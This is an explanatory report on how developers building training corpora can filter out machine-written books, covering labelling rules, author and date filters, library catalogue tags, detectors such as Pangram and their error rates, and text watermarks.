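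China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, are broader. Services that generate text must add a visible notice to it and put a label in the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it, and platforms must check for the metadata and warn readers about content that is, or may be, machine-made. Users can get text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it. A developer collecting recent Chinese text could search for the standard notices and identify some machine-written documents with little effort. But anyone willing to break the rules can easily delete the notice, so text without one may still be machine-written.

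The United States has no comparable federal duty for books. Rasenberger wrote in March 2026 that the Guild had fought for one but that Congress had not acted.

### Why makers of machine-written books stay silent

The best test of voluntary disclosure is Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of 14,419 self-published novels. More than a third contained at least some AI-produced content, but none included a disclosure to readers about whether they did.

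This doesn't show that the authors lied to Amazon, whose records the team couldn't see. They also had no general duty to tell readers. The sample might have missed some authors who disclosed AI use, because it excluded books with essentially no sales and disclosure could hurt sales. But if even 1% of the 2,880 novels with more than 25% AI text carried a disclosure, the team should have found about 29.

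Incentives explain the silence. If some readers avoid machine-written books, an author who used AI loses those readers by admitting it and keeps them by saying nothing, since a short preview rarely shows whether AI wrote the book. Authors who wrote their own books look the same as everyone else, so they might pay for something that sets them apart. Authortegrity's founder, Damon Freeman, gave Writer Beware much the same reason for certifying human books. He thought it would be better to label the AI-generated ones, but their makers were unlikely to submit them.

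The claim that readers care is the weakest part of the argument for certificates. Friedman knows of no study showing that a certificate raises a book's market value and sees little eagerness among publishers to certify. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that machine-written books may compete better when their origin is not disclosed, but say they lack the data to show it.

Penalties from the publishing industry are easier to see. In an essay for Fortune (2026), a memoirist who was open about using AI describes getting excellent reviews, including 9.5 out of 10 in a Publishers Weekly competition, until agents and publishers lost interest when they learned how the book was made. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it largely AI-generated. Even if most readers don't care, authors will keep quiet about using AI if they expect to lose a publisher,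 a reseller or a noticeable minority of readers.

The lack of a Human Authored mark is weak evidence that a book was written by AI, because almost every human-written book is uncertified. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* puts the number of certified titles at about 5,000 in March 2026, while Amazon released roughly 1.45 million ebooks without detected AI text in 2025 alone. One author quoted by Friedman worries that shoppers will take a missing mark to mean AI. That inference would be reasonable if nearly every human-written book carried the mark.

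### What a corpus builder can infer

A likelihood ratio can measure the strength of each signal. It is how many times as likely the signal is for a machine-written book as for a human-written one. A ratio of 1 means the signal does not help tell the two apart.

Machine-written books lack an AI label almost as often as human-written books do, so a developer who excludes only labelled books filters out very little. Suppose 15% of the books in a collection are machine-written and, generously, that 5% of those carry a label, while no human-written books do. Removing the labelled books lowers the machine-written share from 15% to 14.4%. Even if half of the machine-written books had labels, the share would still be about 8%.

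A label marking a book's text as machine-written is strong evidence, because a human author gains little by claiming this falsely. Such a label can justify dropping the book or sampling it less often. A label that reads only "AI" is much weaker evidence, since it may refer to the cover, the narration or a grammar check. Because so few authors disclose AI use, even perfect labels would identify only a small share of machine-written books.

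A certified book is less likely to be machine-written, though nobody knows by how much. If makers of machine-written books were a tenth as likely as human authors to obtain a certificate, the machine-written share among certified books would be under 2% in the same collection. That ratio is an assumption, and it probably varies with the type of author. Fees, identity checks and limits on titles seriously hinder someone who publishes a hundred books a year, but they do little to stop an established writer who used a chatbot for three chapters and thinks this hardly counts. Friedman worries more about such writers than about scammers. After talking with small presses that run Pangram on their authors' work, she guesses that between a quarter and a half of works, particularly nonfiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

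Certificates are also too rare to be a requirement for training data, since requiring one would exclude nearly all recent human writing. If the 5,000 Human Authored titles were each as long as a typical novel, they would supply about 500 million tokens, a trivial amount for a large model.

A better use for these books is to test detectors. Developers need human writing from after 2022 to measure how often a detector wrongly flags it, and certified books are a reasonable source, with the authors' permission. Books certified by Human Authored or Books By People are more suitable than those certified by Proudly Human, which have already passed several detectors and so would make any similar detector's error rate look lower than it is. Books whose authors admit that a model wrote the text can serve as the machine-written examples, though they will probably be easier to detect than other machine-written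 books because their authors have no reason to disguise the prose.

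## Filtering by author, publisher and publication date

Few makers of machine-written books admit to using AI, but they all have to supply a catalogue record, which contains the title, author, publisher, date and identifiers that stores and libraries use to describe a book. The record can show that one name has published more books than a person could write, or that a book came out before chatbots were available. Filters based on the record are easy to run on millions of books, and a corpus builder can apply them before obtaining any of the text. Filtering by author works poorly because names are easy to invent. Filtering by date works much better, but it excludes most of what people have written since 2022.

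### Amazon's limit of three new titles a day

In September 2023, Amazon lowered the number of new titles a KDP publisher can create in a day but did not announce the new limit. Holloway, in *KDP AI Terms Places Limits on Titles*, reports that KDP deliberately withheld the number so that it could respond as the situation changed. KDP soon confirmed to the Authors Guild (2023) that the limit was three and might change. The limit also covers journals and other books with hardly any text, and publishers who reach it can ask for an exemption.

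Amazon's limit of three titles a day allows 1,095 a year, far more than even a very productive user of AI needs. The best-known example is a South African romance writer, pseudonym Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels in 2025. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026) puts her total at 371 titles since February 2025. The limit would have allowed about 1,800 over those 20 months, so even if Hart published everything through one account, she used only about a fifth of her allowance.

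The limit does restrict people who upload raw output in bulk. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* reports that one of Hart's programs generated a complete novel in about 45 minutes while she was giving an interview. At that speed, a program running nonstop could draft 32 novels a day. But Hart runs each draft through AI again to fix the plot and continuity, then has a human proofreader remove any remaining signs of AI. Anyone who revises this much is unlikely to reach the limit of three books a day. Amazon expected the limit to affect very few publishers.

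Amazon's limit of three books a day per account also does little to restrict the total number of machine-written books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated roughly 1.62 million Amazon ebooks with AI text for 2025, and about 1,500 accounts publishing three books every day could have produced them all. By their estimates, the number roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, mostly while the limit was in force. There might have been even more without the limit, but a developer can't assume that it has kept machine-written books scarce.

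### What a blocklist of prolific authors would catch

A corpus builder could set a much lower limit and drop every book by an author who exceeds it. This works best if a few authors produce most of the machine-written books.

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied 824 bylines (the author names on books) in self-published genre fiction that had released at least one AI-heavy novel, meaning one with more than 25% AI text. They compared each byline's monthly output before its first AI-heavy novel with its monthly output over up to 12 months afterwards, excluding the month of release. Output rose for only 311 of the 824. Among the 385 that later released more AI-heavy novels, it rose for 287, or about three in four.

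The figure for the 385 bylines overstates the effect of AI. The group could include only bylines that published again, and some had no earlier books in the data, so a single later novel counted as an increase. Most authors who tried AI did not publish more, but a minority published much more.

A blocklist would work best against that minority. The most productive quarter of the 385, about 96 bylines, accounted for 60.5% of the group's later AI-heavy novels. The most prolific bylines each had dozens of books a year, nearly all of them AI-heavy, so excluding all their books would remove a lot of machine-written text and little else.

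The list would still miss many books. The other 439 bylines had each released at least one AI-heavy novel but released no more while the team followed them. They therefore account for at least 15% of the 2,880 AI-heavy novels in the sample, and counting AI-heavy releases would not make them stand out.

A filter can be accurate and still leave most machine-written books in a collection. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of machine-written books but only 1% of human-written ones carry a name with more than a dozen releases a year, a likelihood ratio of 30. If 15% of the books in a collection are machine-written, about 84% of those under such names would be machine-written, so a filter that removed them all would make few mistakes. But it would lower the machine-written share only from 15% to about 11%.

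### How pen names weaken the filter

Pen names make the problem worse by dividing one person's output into amounts that look normal. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that Hart published her 370 novels under 21 names, an average of less than one book a month per name.

| What the filter counts | New titles a month |
|---|---|
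| Amazon's limit for one publisher | about 91 |
| Hart's total output | about 19 |
| Hart's output per pen name, on average | about 0.9 |

The Straits Times mentions only "more than 10 other pen names". Even with 11 names in all, each would average fewer than two books a month.

A threshold low enough to catch these names would also catch human authors. Hart told the Guardian that she can write 10,000 words a day without AI, which would produce a 75,000-word novel about every eight days. She also knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up with Amazon's ranking, which she believes favours authors who release a new book at least once a month. A developer should also count distinct works rather than editions. Otherwise, the filter will flag Charles Dickens, because any publisher can reissue his novels.

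An author's range of subjects is probably a better sign of machine writing than the number of books. *Robots in the Catalog* (Oliver and Echols, 2026) advises librarians to ask whether an author publishes several books a year on a variety of topics. A romance novelist who publishes 12 books a year may just be fast, but someone who publishes guides to mushrooms, tax law and diabetes within a few weeks probably didn't research them all. This test is easy to run using subject codes, but it would miss Hart, since many of her books are romances.

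Amazon and the aggregators can more easily count an author's books because they pay the person behind the pen names. Amazon could count Hart's books by account instead of by name. A developer who licenses books from an aggregator could ask how many titles each account has published without asking who owns it. This would catch an author who uses 21 names on one account, but not one who also opens accounts in other people's names.

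The simplest author filter searches for a chatbot's name. *Advertising with AI*, a study of ChatGPT-generated books, finds that the most common practice is to name ChatGPT as the sole author. But Hovde (2024), in *Who wrote this??*, cites a Reuters count of only about 200 Amazon books that listed ChatGPT as an author or co-author in February 2023. Amazon released roughly 410,000 ebooks with AI text that year, so the filter would be accurate but would miss almost all of them.

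### Blocking publishers

Some suspicious books don't name an author, which leaves only the publisher to filter on. American Libraries' *Books by Bots* (2025) describes a librarian who suspected that AI had created a book from Bold Kids, a publisher with no website and no authors named on its books. *AI Materials in the Library* (Bellizzi, Perryman and Wiegand, 2026), a training session for Illinois cataloguers, cites the same article and points to the publisher's "suspicious number of books".

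Blocking a publisher removes all its books at once, and Hoopla lets libraries do this. But the method fails for most self-published books, because careful novelists share Amazon's "Independently published" imprint with people who generate a book a day. A publisher with its own imprint can also start another after a developer blocks the first.

A developer could instead drop all self-published books. Among the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested, this would remove about four with no AI text for every one that was more than half AI text. Traditionally published books can contain AI text too. According to The Straits Times, a publisher confirmed in October 2026 that the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thelyson Orelien had used AI for a novel shortlisted for the Goncourt, a leading French literary prize.

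Still, traditional publishers probably release far fewer machine-written books, because an editor has to choose each title and may ask how the author wrote it. A developer who mainly wants well-edited prose could reasonably leave out recent self-published books. But most new titles are self-published, so the same filter would remove most of what a developer needs to represent what people now write and read.

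### Earlier floods of automated books

People were publishing books in bulk long before ChatGPT. By 2008, the business school professor Philip M. Parker had used software to compile more than 200,000 titles, many of them market reports that put figures for different products into the same template. Soon afterwards, imprints such as Alphascript and Betascript sold bound collections of Wikipedia articles, many of which credited the same three editors. Printing on demand made such books cheap to publish, because publishers printed a copy only after someone ordered it.

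Name filters would have worked well against both Parker and the Wikipedia reprinters. Parker put his own name on his books, and the reprinters reused the same few imprints and editors. Deduplication should also remove most of the reprinted articles from a corpus that already contains Wikipedia. Today's makers of machine-written novels are harder to filter because they have more reason to hide and because their books don't share a template or copy a known source word for word.

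The Creative Penn, a website for self-published authors, lists several later waves of junk on Amazon. By 2011, the novelist J. A. Konrath was already mocking predictions that self-publishing would bring a "tsunami of crap". Press reports in 2018 described fake books that criminals could use to launder money, and reports in 2019 described plagiarism, paid clicks and books padded with extra material. Amazon's catalogue was never a clean collection of human writing, so a filter that removes only chatbot-written books will leave the older junk in place.

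### Why book databases include machine-written books

Respected book databases can't be relied on to exclude machine-written books, because most exist to identify books rather than recommend them, and so need records of bad books as much as good ones. Hovde explains that a catalogue record describes a book, including its title and number of pages, and its relationships to people, subjects and other works. These details help readers find the right edition and scholars see what an author has published.

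The Internet Speculative Fiction Database (ISFDB) is a volunteer project that catalogues science fiction, fantasy and supernatural horror. Under its *Policy*, editors accept self-published books in print and any ebook with a unique identifier, such as an ISBN or ASIN. They do not delete titles they know were published. As of April 2024, the policy had no rule on AI-generated works, so a machine-written fantasy novel with an ASIN qualified on the same terms as any other.

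This policy makes sense for a historical record, since future scholars of the genre will want to know what was on sale in 2025, whether a person or a machine wrote it. But corpus builders can't treat an ISFDB entry as evidence of quality or human authorship. They also can't rely on the database to link an author's pen names, because its editors leave out pseudonyms that the author hasn't made public, even when they know them.

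Goodreads, Amazon's site for readers' reviews, also lists books that librarians suspect are AI-generated. Bellizzi and colleagues describe one with 135 pages, a cover that looks AI-made, inconsistent series labels and an author who published numerous books in a short time. None of these signs proves much alone, and a low page count is normal for some kinds of book. Their checklist also treats having no other works as a warning sign, which would flag every first-time novelist.

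### Tags added by librarians

Libraries do mark some AI-generated books, and they don't always wait for the publisher to admit it. Many follow rules from the Program for Cooperative Cataloging, a group of libraries that share records and standards. It issued guidance on AI-generated works in February 2024 and updated it in May 2026. Hovde explains that the 2024 guidance treats a chatbot as software, so cataloguers list it as a "related work" instead of an author. In MARC, the format that most library catalogues use, the record for an invented book might include these lines:

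```text
100 1_ $a Marsh, Ella.
245 14 $a The lighthouse cat / $c Ella Marsh.
500 __ $a Text generated by ChatGPT.
655 _7 $a AI-generated content. $2 aat
730 0_ $i Related work: $a ChatGPT.
```

Field 100 gives the author, 245 the title and 500 a general note. Field 655 holds a term for the type of work, and 730 lists the chatbot. Software could search for the last two fields in seconds.

Cataloguing guidance and Amazon define "AI-generated" differently. Bellizzi and colleagues tell cataloguers to use "AI-generated content" for works that AI generated in full and "AI-assisted content" for works it generated in part. Amazon would call the AI text in either kind of book AI-generated. The "related work" field is broader still, because SHARE's *Member Comment Requested for the Proposed AI/Computer-Generated Material Policy*, a draft from the Illinois library consortium behind the training session,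 also uses it for translations made with AI, including translations of books that people wrote.

The main weakness of these tags is that few books have them. Hovde's quick search of the University of Maryland's catalogue found about half a dozen titles with acknowledged AI use. Most machine-written books are credited to human authors, so cataloguers often have to guess, and libraries treat suspected cases differently. Oliver and Echols compare three university libraries. One returns the book to the vendor instead of cataloguing it. Another mentions even suspected AI content in the summary, which readers usually see first. The third follows the shared rules and adds a note on how much AI seems to have contributed. The same book could therefore be tagged in one catalogue and absent from another.

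Catalogue records may also be AI-generated. OCLC, which runs WorldCat, a catalogue shared by libraries around the world, will not stop members from adding AI-generated metadata. This metadata could introduce mistakes into the fields that a filter uses, including the publication date, whether a person or a model wrote the book.

### Machine-written books in Google Books

Google Books contains library scans and files supplied by publishers. New self-published books presumably arrive mostly as files, without a librarian choosing them. Maiberg (2024), in *Google Books Is Indexing AI-Generated Garbage*, found machine-written books there by searching for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase typical of ChatGPT's answers at the time. The search returned dozens of books. Some were human-written books about AI that quoted the phrase, but most in the first eight pages of results appeared to be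 AI-generated and on other subjects.

Unlike a catalogue filter, this search uses the books' text, and it finds only books whose makers carelessly left the phrase in. It shows that machine-written books had entered Google Books by April 2024, but not how many. Google responded that it would continue to evaluate its approach as publishing evolves.

These books could affect Google's Ngram Viewer as well as search results. The viewer charts how often words appear in books from each year, and researchers use it to study how language changes. Oliver and Echols include "delve" among the words that AI overuses. If "delve" became more common in books from 2024, researchers could not tell from the chart alone whether people had started using it more or chatbots had written more of the books. A developer who uses word counts to recognise machine-written text has the same problem, because the counts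 need to come from human writing and recent books may include machine-written text.

Machine-written books in the index could also distort research on such books. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched novels for phrases of at least five words that appeared in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. These phrases covered 41.6% of the text of the 200 top-earning AI-heavy novels and 37.2% of the 200 top-earning novels with no AI text. The team concluded that successful AI-heavy novels draw more on the distinctive language of existing books.

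But some of those existing books may themselves be machine-written, so part of the overlap could come from chatbots reusing the same phrases. The team removed the novels it was testing from the index, so no book could match itself, and it acknowledges that a rare phrase is not necessarily human-written. A good check would be to repeat the comparison using only books published before December 2022.

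### Keeping only books from before December 2022

A date cut-off could do the same for a whole training corpus. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so a developer who keeps only books published before December 2022 excludes nearly everything a chatbot wrote. Reimers and Waldfogel found almost no AI text in ebooks from before 2023, and close to zero sales of AI-heavy genre novels in early 2023. A later cut-off would be noticeably worse, because about 13% of genre novels released in 2023 were already AI-heavy.

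A few older books contain computer-generated text. Oliver and Echols describe *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984), which contains prose and poetry by a program called Racter, and *Just This Once* (1993), a novel that a programmer produced using software to imitate the bestselling author Jacqueline Susann. Such books are rare enough to ignore, but Parker's reports and the Wikipedia reprints are far more numerous. A date cut-off would keep them all, so a developer still needs deduplication and a publisher filter for the older material.

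### Wrong and misleading dates

The cut-off is only as reliable as the date in the record, which may be when a particular edition was published rather than when the text was written. Bellizzi and colleagues warn that reprints may show the year of the reprint, so a filter could discard a 2024 reprint of a Victorian novel.

The type of copy also affects the date. Under OCLC's *Special Cataloging Guidelines*, an online copy or print-on-demand reproduction keeps the original's date, as long as the content is identical. A 1995 novel digitised in 2024 should therefore still have a 1995 date in WorldCat. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary reprints, so a 2024 reprint of the same novel could have a separate record with the later date.

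A developer could match books by title and author and use the earliest date in any record. This would keep many old books from being wrongly excluded, but it could also let in machine-written text. A 2025 edition of a 2018 travel guide might contain new chapters written by a chatbot, and the matching would date it to 2018. The same could happen if an author replaced an ebook's file without changing its listing.

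For a developer with plenty of old books, a date that is too early is the worse error, because it lets in the machine-written text that the cut-off is meant to exclude, while a date that is too late only loses some human writing. A cautious developer should therefore use the earliest date only after checking that the two texts match.

The date when someone obtained a text is safer to filter by than any date in its catalogue record, because a file downloaded in 2021 can't contain a chapter written in 2024. Developers should keep the original download and scanning dates, and treat a newly downloaded copy of an old book with more suspicion than one they already had.

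### What a date cut-off loses

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that Amazon released about 2.65 million ebooks with AI text from 2023 to 2025, and about 4 million without it. A publication-date cut-off that removed all of these books would lose roughly three ebooks without AI text for every two with it. The loss also grows each year. The cut-off will exclude four years of books by December 2026 and ten by 2032.

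The loss matters more for some subjects than others. A novel from 2019 can probably teach a model about plot and dialogue as well as one from 2025, but a travel guide or programming manual from 2019 may be out of date on prices, laws or software. Travel and computing are also among the subjects with the most AI text, so recent books are least trustworthy in some of the subjects where developers need them most. News, research papers and software documentation can supply many of the missing facts, but they may also contain AI text, and they are a poor substitute for a long history or biography that draws on recent evidence.

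Some book collections, including Institutional Books and the Common Pile's set of American books from before 1929, already have a much earlier cut-off because their builders wanted books they could share without infringing copyright. Excluding machine-written books was a side effect. These collections are safer than a corpus that stops in 2022, but they leave out most of the twentieth century, which gives a model a very dated picture of science, society and everyday English. A developer worried only about machine-written books doesn't need such an early cut-off, because a 2022 cut-off adds nearly a century of books at almost no extra risk. The developer would still need permission to use those books or a legal exception that allows it.

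## Detecting machine-written text in whole books

A catalogue record rarely shows whether a chatbot wrote a recent book by an unfamiliar author, so a developer who wants recent human writing has to test the text itself. The best commercial detectors are now very good at recognising long English prose that comes straight from a chatbot. They are less reliable on text that someone has edited, translated or scanned. Even with a tiny error rate, errors accumulate when a detector checks hundreds of passages in every book.

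### How a trained detector works

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and chatbots tend to pick more probable words than human writers do. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Binoculars, a free detector, divides a text's perplexity by a second figure that reflects how hard the text is to predict in general, so that an unusual subject doesn't make machine text look human.

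Pangram's detector, which both large studies of new books used, learns from labelled examples instead. In *Pangram 3.1*, Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) describe it as a language model that outputs a category rather than the next word. Its human examples include books, essays, reviews and news articles. For the machine examples, the company uses "synthetic mirroring", in which a chatbot writes a counterpart to a human text on the same subject. Because the subjects match, the detector has to rely on differences in the writing.

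The company also trains the detector on human text that AI has edited lightly or heavily. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) showed that such text differs measurably from both human writing and fully generated text. The detector therefore gives a score between 0 and 1 for how much AI contributed. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) classes scores up to 0.25 as human, scores of 0.75 or more as AI, and those in between as light or moderate AI assistance.

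The detector can process only 1,024 tokens at once, or about 770 words. In a longer text, it first scores overlapping stretches and rescans places where the score is uncertain or changes suddenly. It then groups neighbouring sentences with similar scores into windows and removes some outliers. The company biases the results towards "human", so that a false positive is a fifth as likely as a false negative. The detector can't pick out a single machine-written sentence, because it is accurate only on passages of about 75 words or more.

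### From window labels to a book score

The score that Chakrabarty and colleagues gave each novel pools the windows from all its chapters, which they ran through Pangram 3.3:

book score = 100 × (windows not labelled "Human Written") ÷ (all windows)

A score of 0 means "no AI text", a score above 0 and up to 25 means "light AI text", and anything higher means "substantial AI text". In a novel of 300 windows, one flagged window is enough for the light group and 76 for the substantial group.

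The formula counts a lightly assisted window the same as a fully generated one. Pangram's definition of light assistance includes spelling and grammar fixes, so a novelist who used a chatbot only for copyediting could score 30%, while one who had a chatbot write every fifth chapter could score 20%. Some books in the substantial group may therefore contain less generated text than some in the light group.

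A corpus builder can avoid this problem by counting only the words in AI-generated windows. Pangram's software returns separate fractions for AI-generated and AI-assisted text, along with the number of words in each window. The resulting score would be closer to what most people mean by a machine-written book.

### Stated error rates and independent tests

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the company's own evaluation on 473,826 human-written and 92,919 machine-written texts, in which the detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of the human texts and missed 0.14% of the machine ones. The false-positive rate was 0.01% for long-form creative writing in English but 0.49% for poetry, which produced about a third of all the false positives despite making up less than 3% of the human-written texts. Masrour and colleagues warn that lists, instructions, technical manuals and templated writing are more prone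 to false positives, which matters for cookbooks and programming guides.

Outside tests broadly support the low false-positive rate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram with two commercial rivals and an open detector, and found that Pangram has "near-perfect accuracy across long and medium length texts" (quoted in Reimers and Waldfogel).

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. That is consistent with a false-positive rate of 0.04%, but a test this small can't rule out a rate as high as 0.6%. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 from fiction. A false-positive rate of about 10% on fiction would make it a poor choice for filtering novels.

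In the most relevant test, described in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the moderator of an online romance-book community ran printed books through the detector Pangram. The moderator worried that Pangram might have memorised old books and labelled them human for that reason, so the test used 45 forgotten books with no digital edition on Amazon or the Internet Archive. The moderator bought the books, cut off their spines and scanned the pages. Pangram flagged four of the 8,029 text windows, which averaged 359 words, as machine-written. All four contained text that the scanning software had invented, so Pangram made no clear mistakes.

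The free version of Pangram's detector wrongly flags much more human text than the commercial version. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested both on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when almost no machine text existed. They had set the free version's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a standard benchmark, but it flagged 1,593 of the old pages, or 7.9%. Pangram 4, the newest commercial version, flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593. A developer should therefore measure false positives on old books from its own collection instead of relying on a benchmark rate.

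The earlier evaluation's false-negative rate of 0.14% looks too optimistic. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that Pangram 4 misses 0.34% of machine text in the company's tests, a sixth of its predecessor's rate. The predecessor therefore missed about 2%, many times the earlier figure. The later test covered 26 text-generating models, according to *Pangram 4 review*, a post on the blog of the software vendor eesel AI.

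Visokay and colleagues' results look even worse, implying that Pangram 4 missed roughly 13% of the machine text in RAID, a public benchmark built mostly with models from around 2023. Masrour and colleagues report that the older Pangram 3.3 missed less than 1% of a random sample from RAID. The two teams may have used different parts of the benchmark, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on a single figure.

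Misses matter less for whole books than for short texts. If a chatbot wrote an entire novel and the detector missed 13% of its windows, the book would still score 87%. But misses could be concentrated in particular books, because an author who finds a model or prompt that fools the detector will probably use it throughout the book.

### How false flags add up in a long book

The 0.04% rate applies to texts, but a book's score depends on windows. If each window of human prose independently had a 0.04% chance of a false flag, a novel of 300 windows would have an 88.7% chance (0.9996^300) of having no false flags. About 11% of novels written entirely by humans would therefore have at least one false flag and wrongly count as containing AI text. Almost none would score above 25%, since that takes 76 false flags and the average would be 0.12.

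False flags at this rate could explain much of Chakrabarty and colleagues' "light AI text" group of 2,471 novels. If the 9,068 novels with no flags are 88.7% of the wholly human ones, there are about 10,220 wholly human novels, and about 1,160 of them are in the light group by mistake, making up 47% of it. The table shows how much this share depends on the error rate and book length.

| False-flag rate per window | Windows per novel | Human novels with a false flag | Share of light group explained |
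|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 300 | 11.3% | 47% |
| 0.04% | 200 | 7.7% | 31% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 3.0% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 2.0% | 7% |

The two lower rows are probably closer to the truth. The company's rate for long-form creative writing is 0.01% per text, and many of those texts presumably contained several windows. A rate of 0.04% would have produced about three false flags in the 45 scanned books, but there were none. A 75,000-word novel also has only about 210 windows of 359 words.

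The sales figures also suggest that false flags affected fewer than 11% of human novels. False flags should be about as common in human novels from early 2023 as in later ones, so at a rate of 11%, books with flagged windows should have accounted for roughly a tenth of sales even then. But Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels with no AI text accounted for nearly 100% of sales in early 2023.

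An older result suggests a higher error rate. The Decoder reports that Pangram 3.0 labelled 99.84% of human essays fully human and nearly all the rest slightly AI-assisted. The book score counts any label other than human, so the error rate for those essays is 0.16%. If every window independently had that error rate, 38% of human novels would be flagged. That is far more than the light group contains, so the rate is too high for these books.

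Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Visokay and colleagues found that the free detector's false positives clustered on particular websites, and an author's unusual style could similarly cause several in one book. Clustering would reduce the number of human novels with any false flags but make it more likely that one scores above 25%.

Errors probably account for around a tenth of the light group. Most of the rest presumably contain some AI editing or a few generated passages. A corpus builder can avoid nearly all the errors by ignoring flags in books with only one or two flagged windows. Even at the 0.04% rate, only about one human novel in 4,000 would have three or more false flags if the flags were independent.

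### Edited text

Dibia (2026) points out in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* that detection depends heavily on how the text was produced. In Epoch AI's test, the detector Pangram caught all 297 passages that chatbots wrote from a simple prompt. When the chatbots were given five passages by a real author to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of the results, including only one of the 99 fiction passages but a quarter of the scientific ones. Developers should therefore expect more misses in scholarly nonfiction than in novels. Epoch AI did not test text that had been paraphrased by software or edited by hand.

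Human editing can make machine text harder to detect. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much AI has edited each word. Its overall results closely match those of EditLens. The tool's score fell when people edited machine-written text and barely changed when they edited human text. A novelist who generates a draft and then rewrites much of it could therefore get a low score, although Amazon would still call the text AI-generated.

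Detectors differ in how well they identify text that a person and a chatbot wrote together. Visokay and colleagues tested 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with current language models, which typically supplied about three quarters of the words. The free Pangram detector flagged 94.2% of these texts, while the perplexity-based Binoculars detector flagged 34.1%. A corpus builder who expects many co-written books should be wary of relying on perplexity alone.

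Human text that AI has polished poses the opposite risk. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as common. A trained detector can detect such words, but the paper's 14 simple measures of style miss them. According to eesel AI, Pangram 3 labelled only 0.18% of polished student writing as fully AI-generated. But the book score also counts windows labelled "lightly assisted", so a human novel that AI has polished throughout could score above 25%.

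A trivial edit can also change some detectors' results. The Week's *When bots write books* describes how Antonio Bricio, an aspiring science fiction writer, ran his manuscript through Originality.ai. The detector reported 100% certainty that he had used AI. After he deleted a few sentences, it classified the whole manuscript as human-written. A corpus builder could guard against this by testing a book several times with different passages removed, though every extra test adds to the cost.

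### Translations and non-native English

A machine translation of a human-written novel is hard to classify because a person invented the story and software chose the words. Pangram counts translation as light AI assistance, so such a novel could get a very high score. The result seems to depend on the translation software. Masrour and colleagues ran 600 human academic texts through Google Translate, and the detector flagged only one (0.17%). Pangram (2026) says its false-positive rate on Google-translated text rose slightly with version 3.3 and that it is still working out how to report AI translations. The detector may well flag chatbot translations more often than Google's, since a chatbot's style can carry over into the translation.

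Writers who learned English as a second language have long worried about being falsely accused of using AI, because simple and conventional phrasing can look like a chatbot's. Pangram 3.3 flagged none of 91 essays by non-native writers in a well-known test set. The result is encouraging, but 91 essays are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3%. A developer could get a better estimate from novels that non-native writers published in English before 2022.

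Detection is much weaker in languages other than English. In Visokay and colleagues' tests on non-English machine text, the free detector caught 36% and Pangram 4 caught 71%. The texts came from models of around 2023 and covered only some languages, so these rates may not hold for, say, French or Japanese novels. A developer building a multilingual corpus needs to test detectors separately on each language.

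### Scanned books

AI-based scanning software can add machine-written text to a book published long before ChatGPT. In the test with 45 old books, the moderator used software from the AI company Mistral to turn page images into text. The software generated tables for blank pages, including one in Chinese in *Double Duty Nurse*. Pangram's four flags therefore correctly detected machine-written text, but in books written by people.

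Developers who scan print books by the million should compare flagged passages with the page images before rejecting a book, and repair the text if the scanning software caused the error. A flagged passage in a book from 1960 is almost certainly either a scanning error or a false positive, so developers can also use a detector as an inexpensive check on the scanning.

### Models newer than the detector

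Detectors can lag behind new language models. When Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026, it acknowledged that the previous version had mistaken some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models for human writing. The company reported that the update improved detection threefold for GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold for Claude Opus 4.7.

The previous version also sometimes labelled the later parts of machine-written texts as human when the texts were longer than 2,000 words. Many chapters are longer than that, so a developer who scanned books before May 2026 may have underestimated how much of them was machine-written. Version 3.3 greatly reduced this error. Developers should record which version they used for each book and rescan the most recent books after an update.

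### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. Google DeepMind's SynthID adds one to text from Gemini, Google's chatbot. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token. SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to give each candidate a score that looks random, then favours candidates with high scores. The text still reads normally, but anyone with the key can recalculate the scores and check whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

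Books suit this method because they are long. Suppose that each token scores 0 or 1, that ordinary text averages 0.5 and that watermarked text averages 0.55. The difference is about three times the typical random variation over 1,000 tokens, and about 32 times over a 100,000-token novel. If heavy revision left the watermark in only a tenth of the novel's tokens, the difference would still be about three times the random variation.

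The main problem is that watermarking depends on the model's developer, who has to add the watermark while the model generates the text, then share the key or offer a checking service. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. SynthID, the watermark in Gemini, also can't identify text from models that don't use it, and Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2025 survey in which 85% of authors who used AI used ChatGPT. Even when text is watermarked, people can remove most of the pattern by having another model rewrite it.

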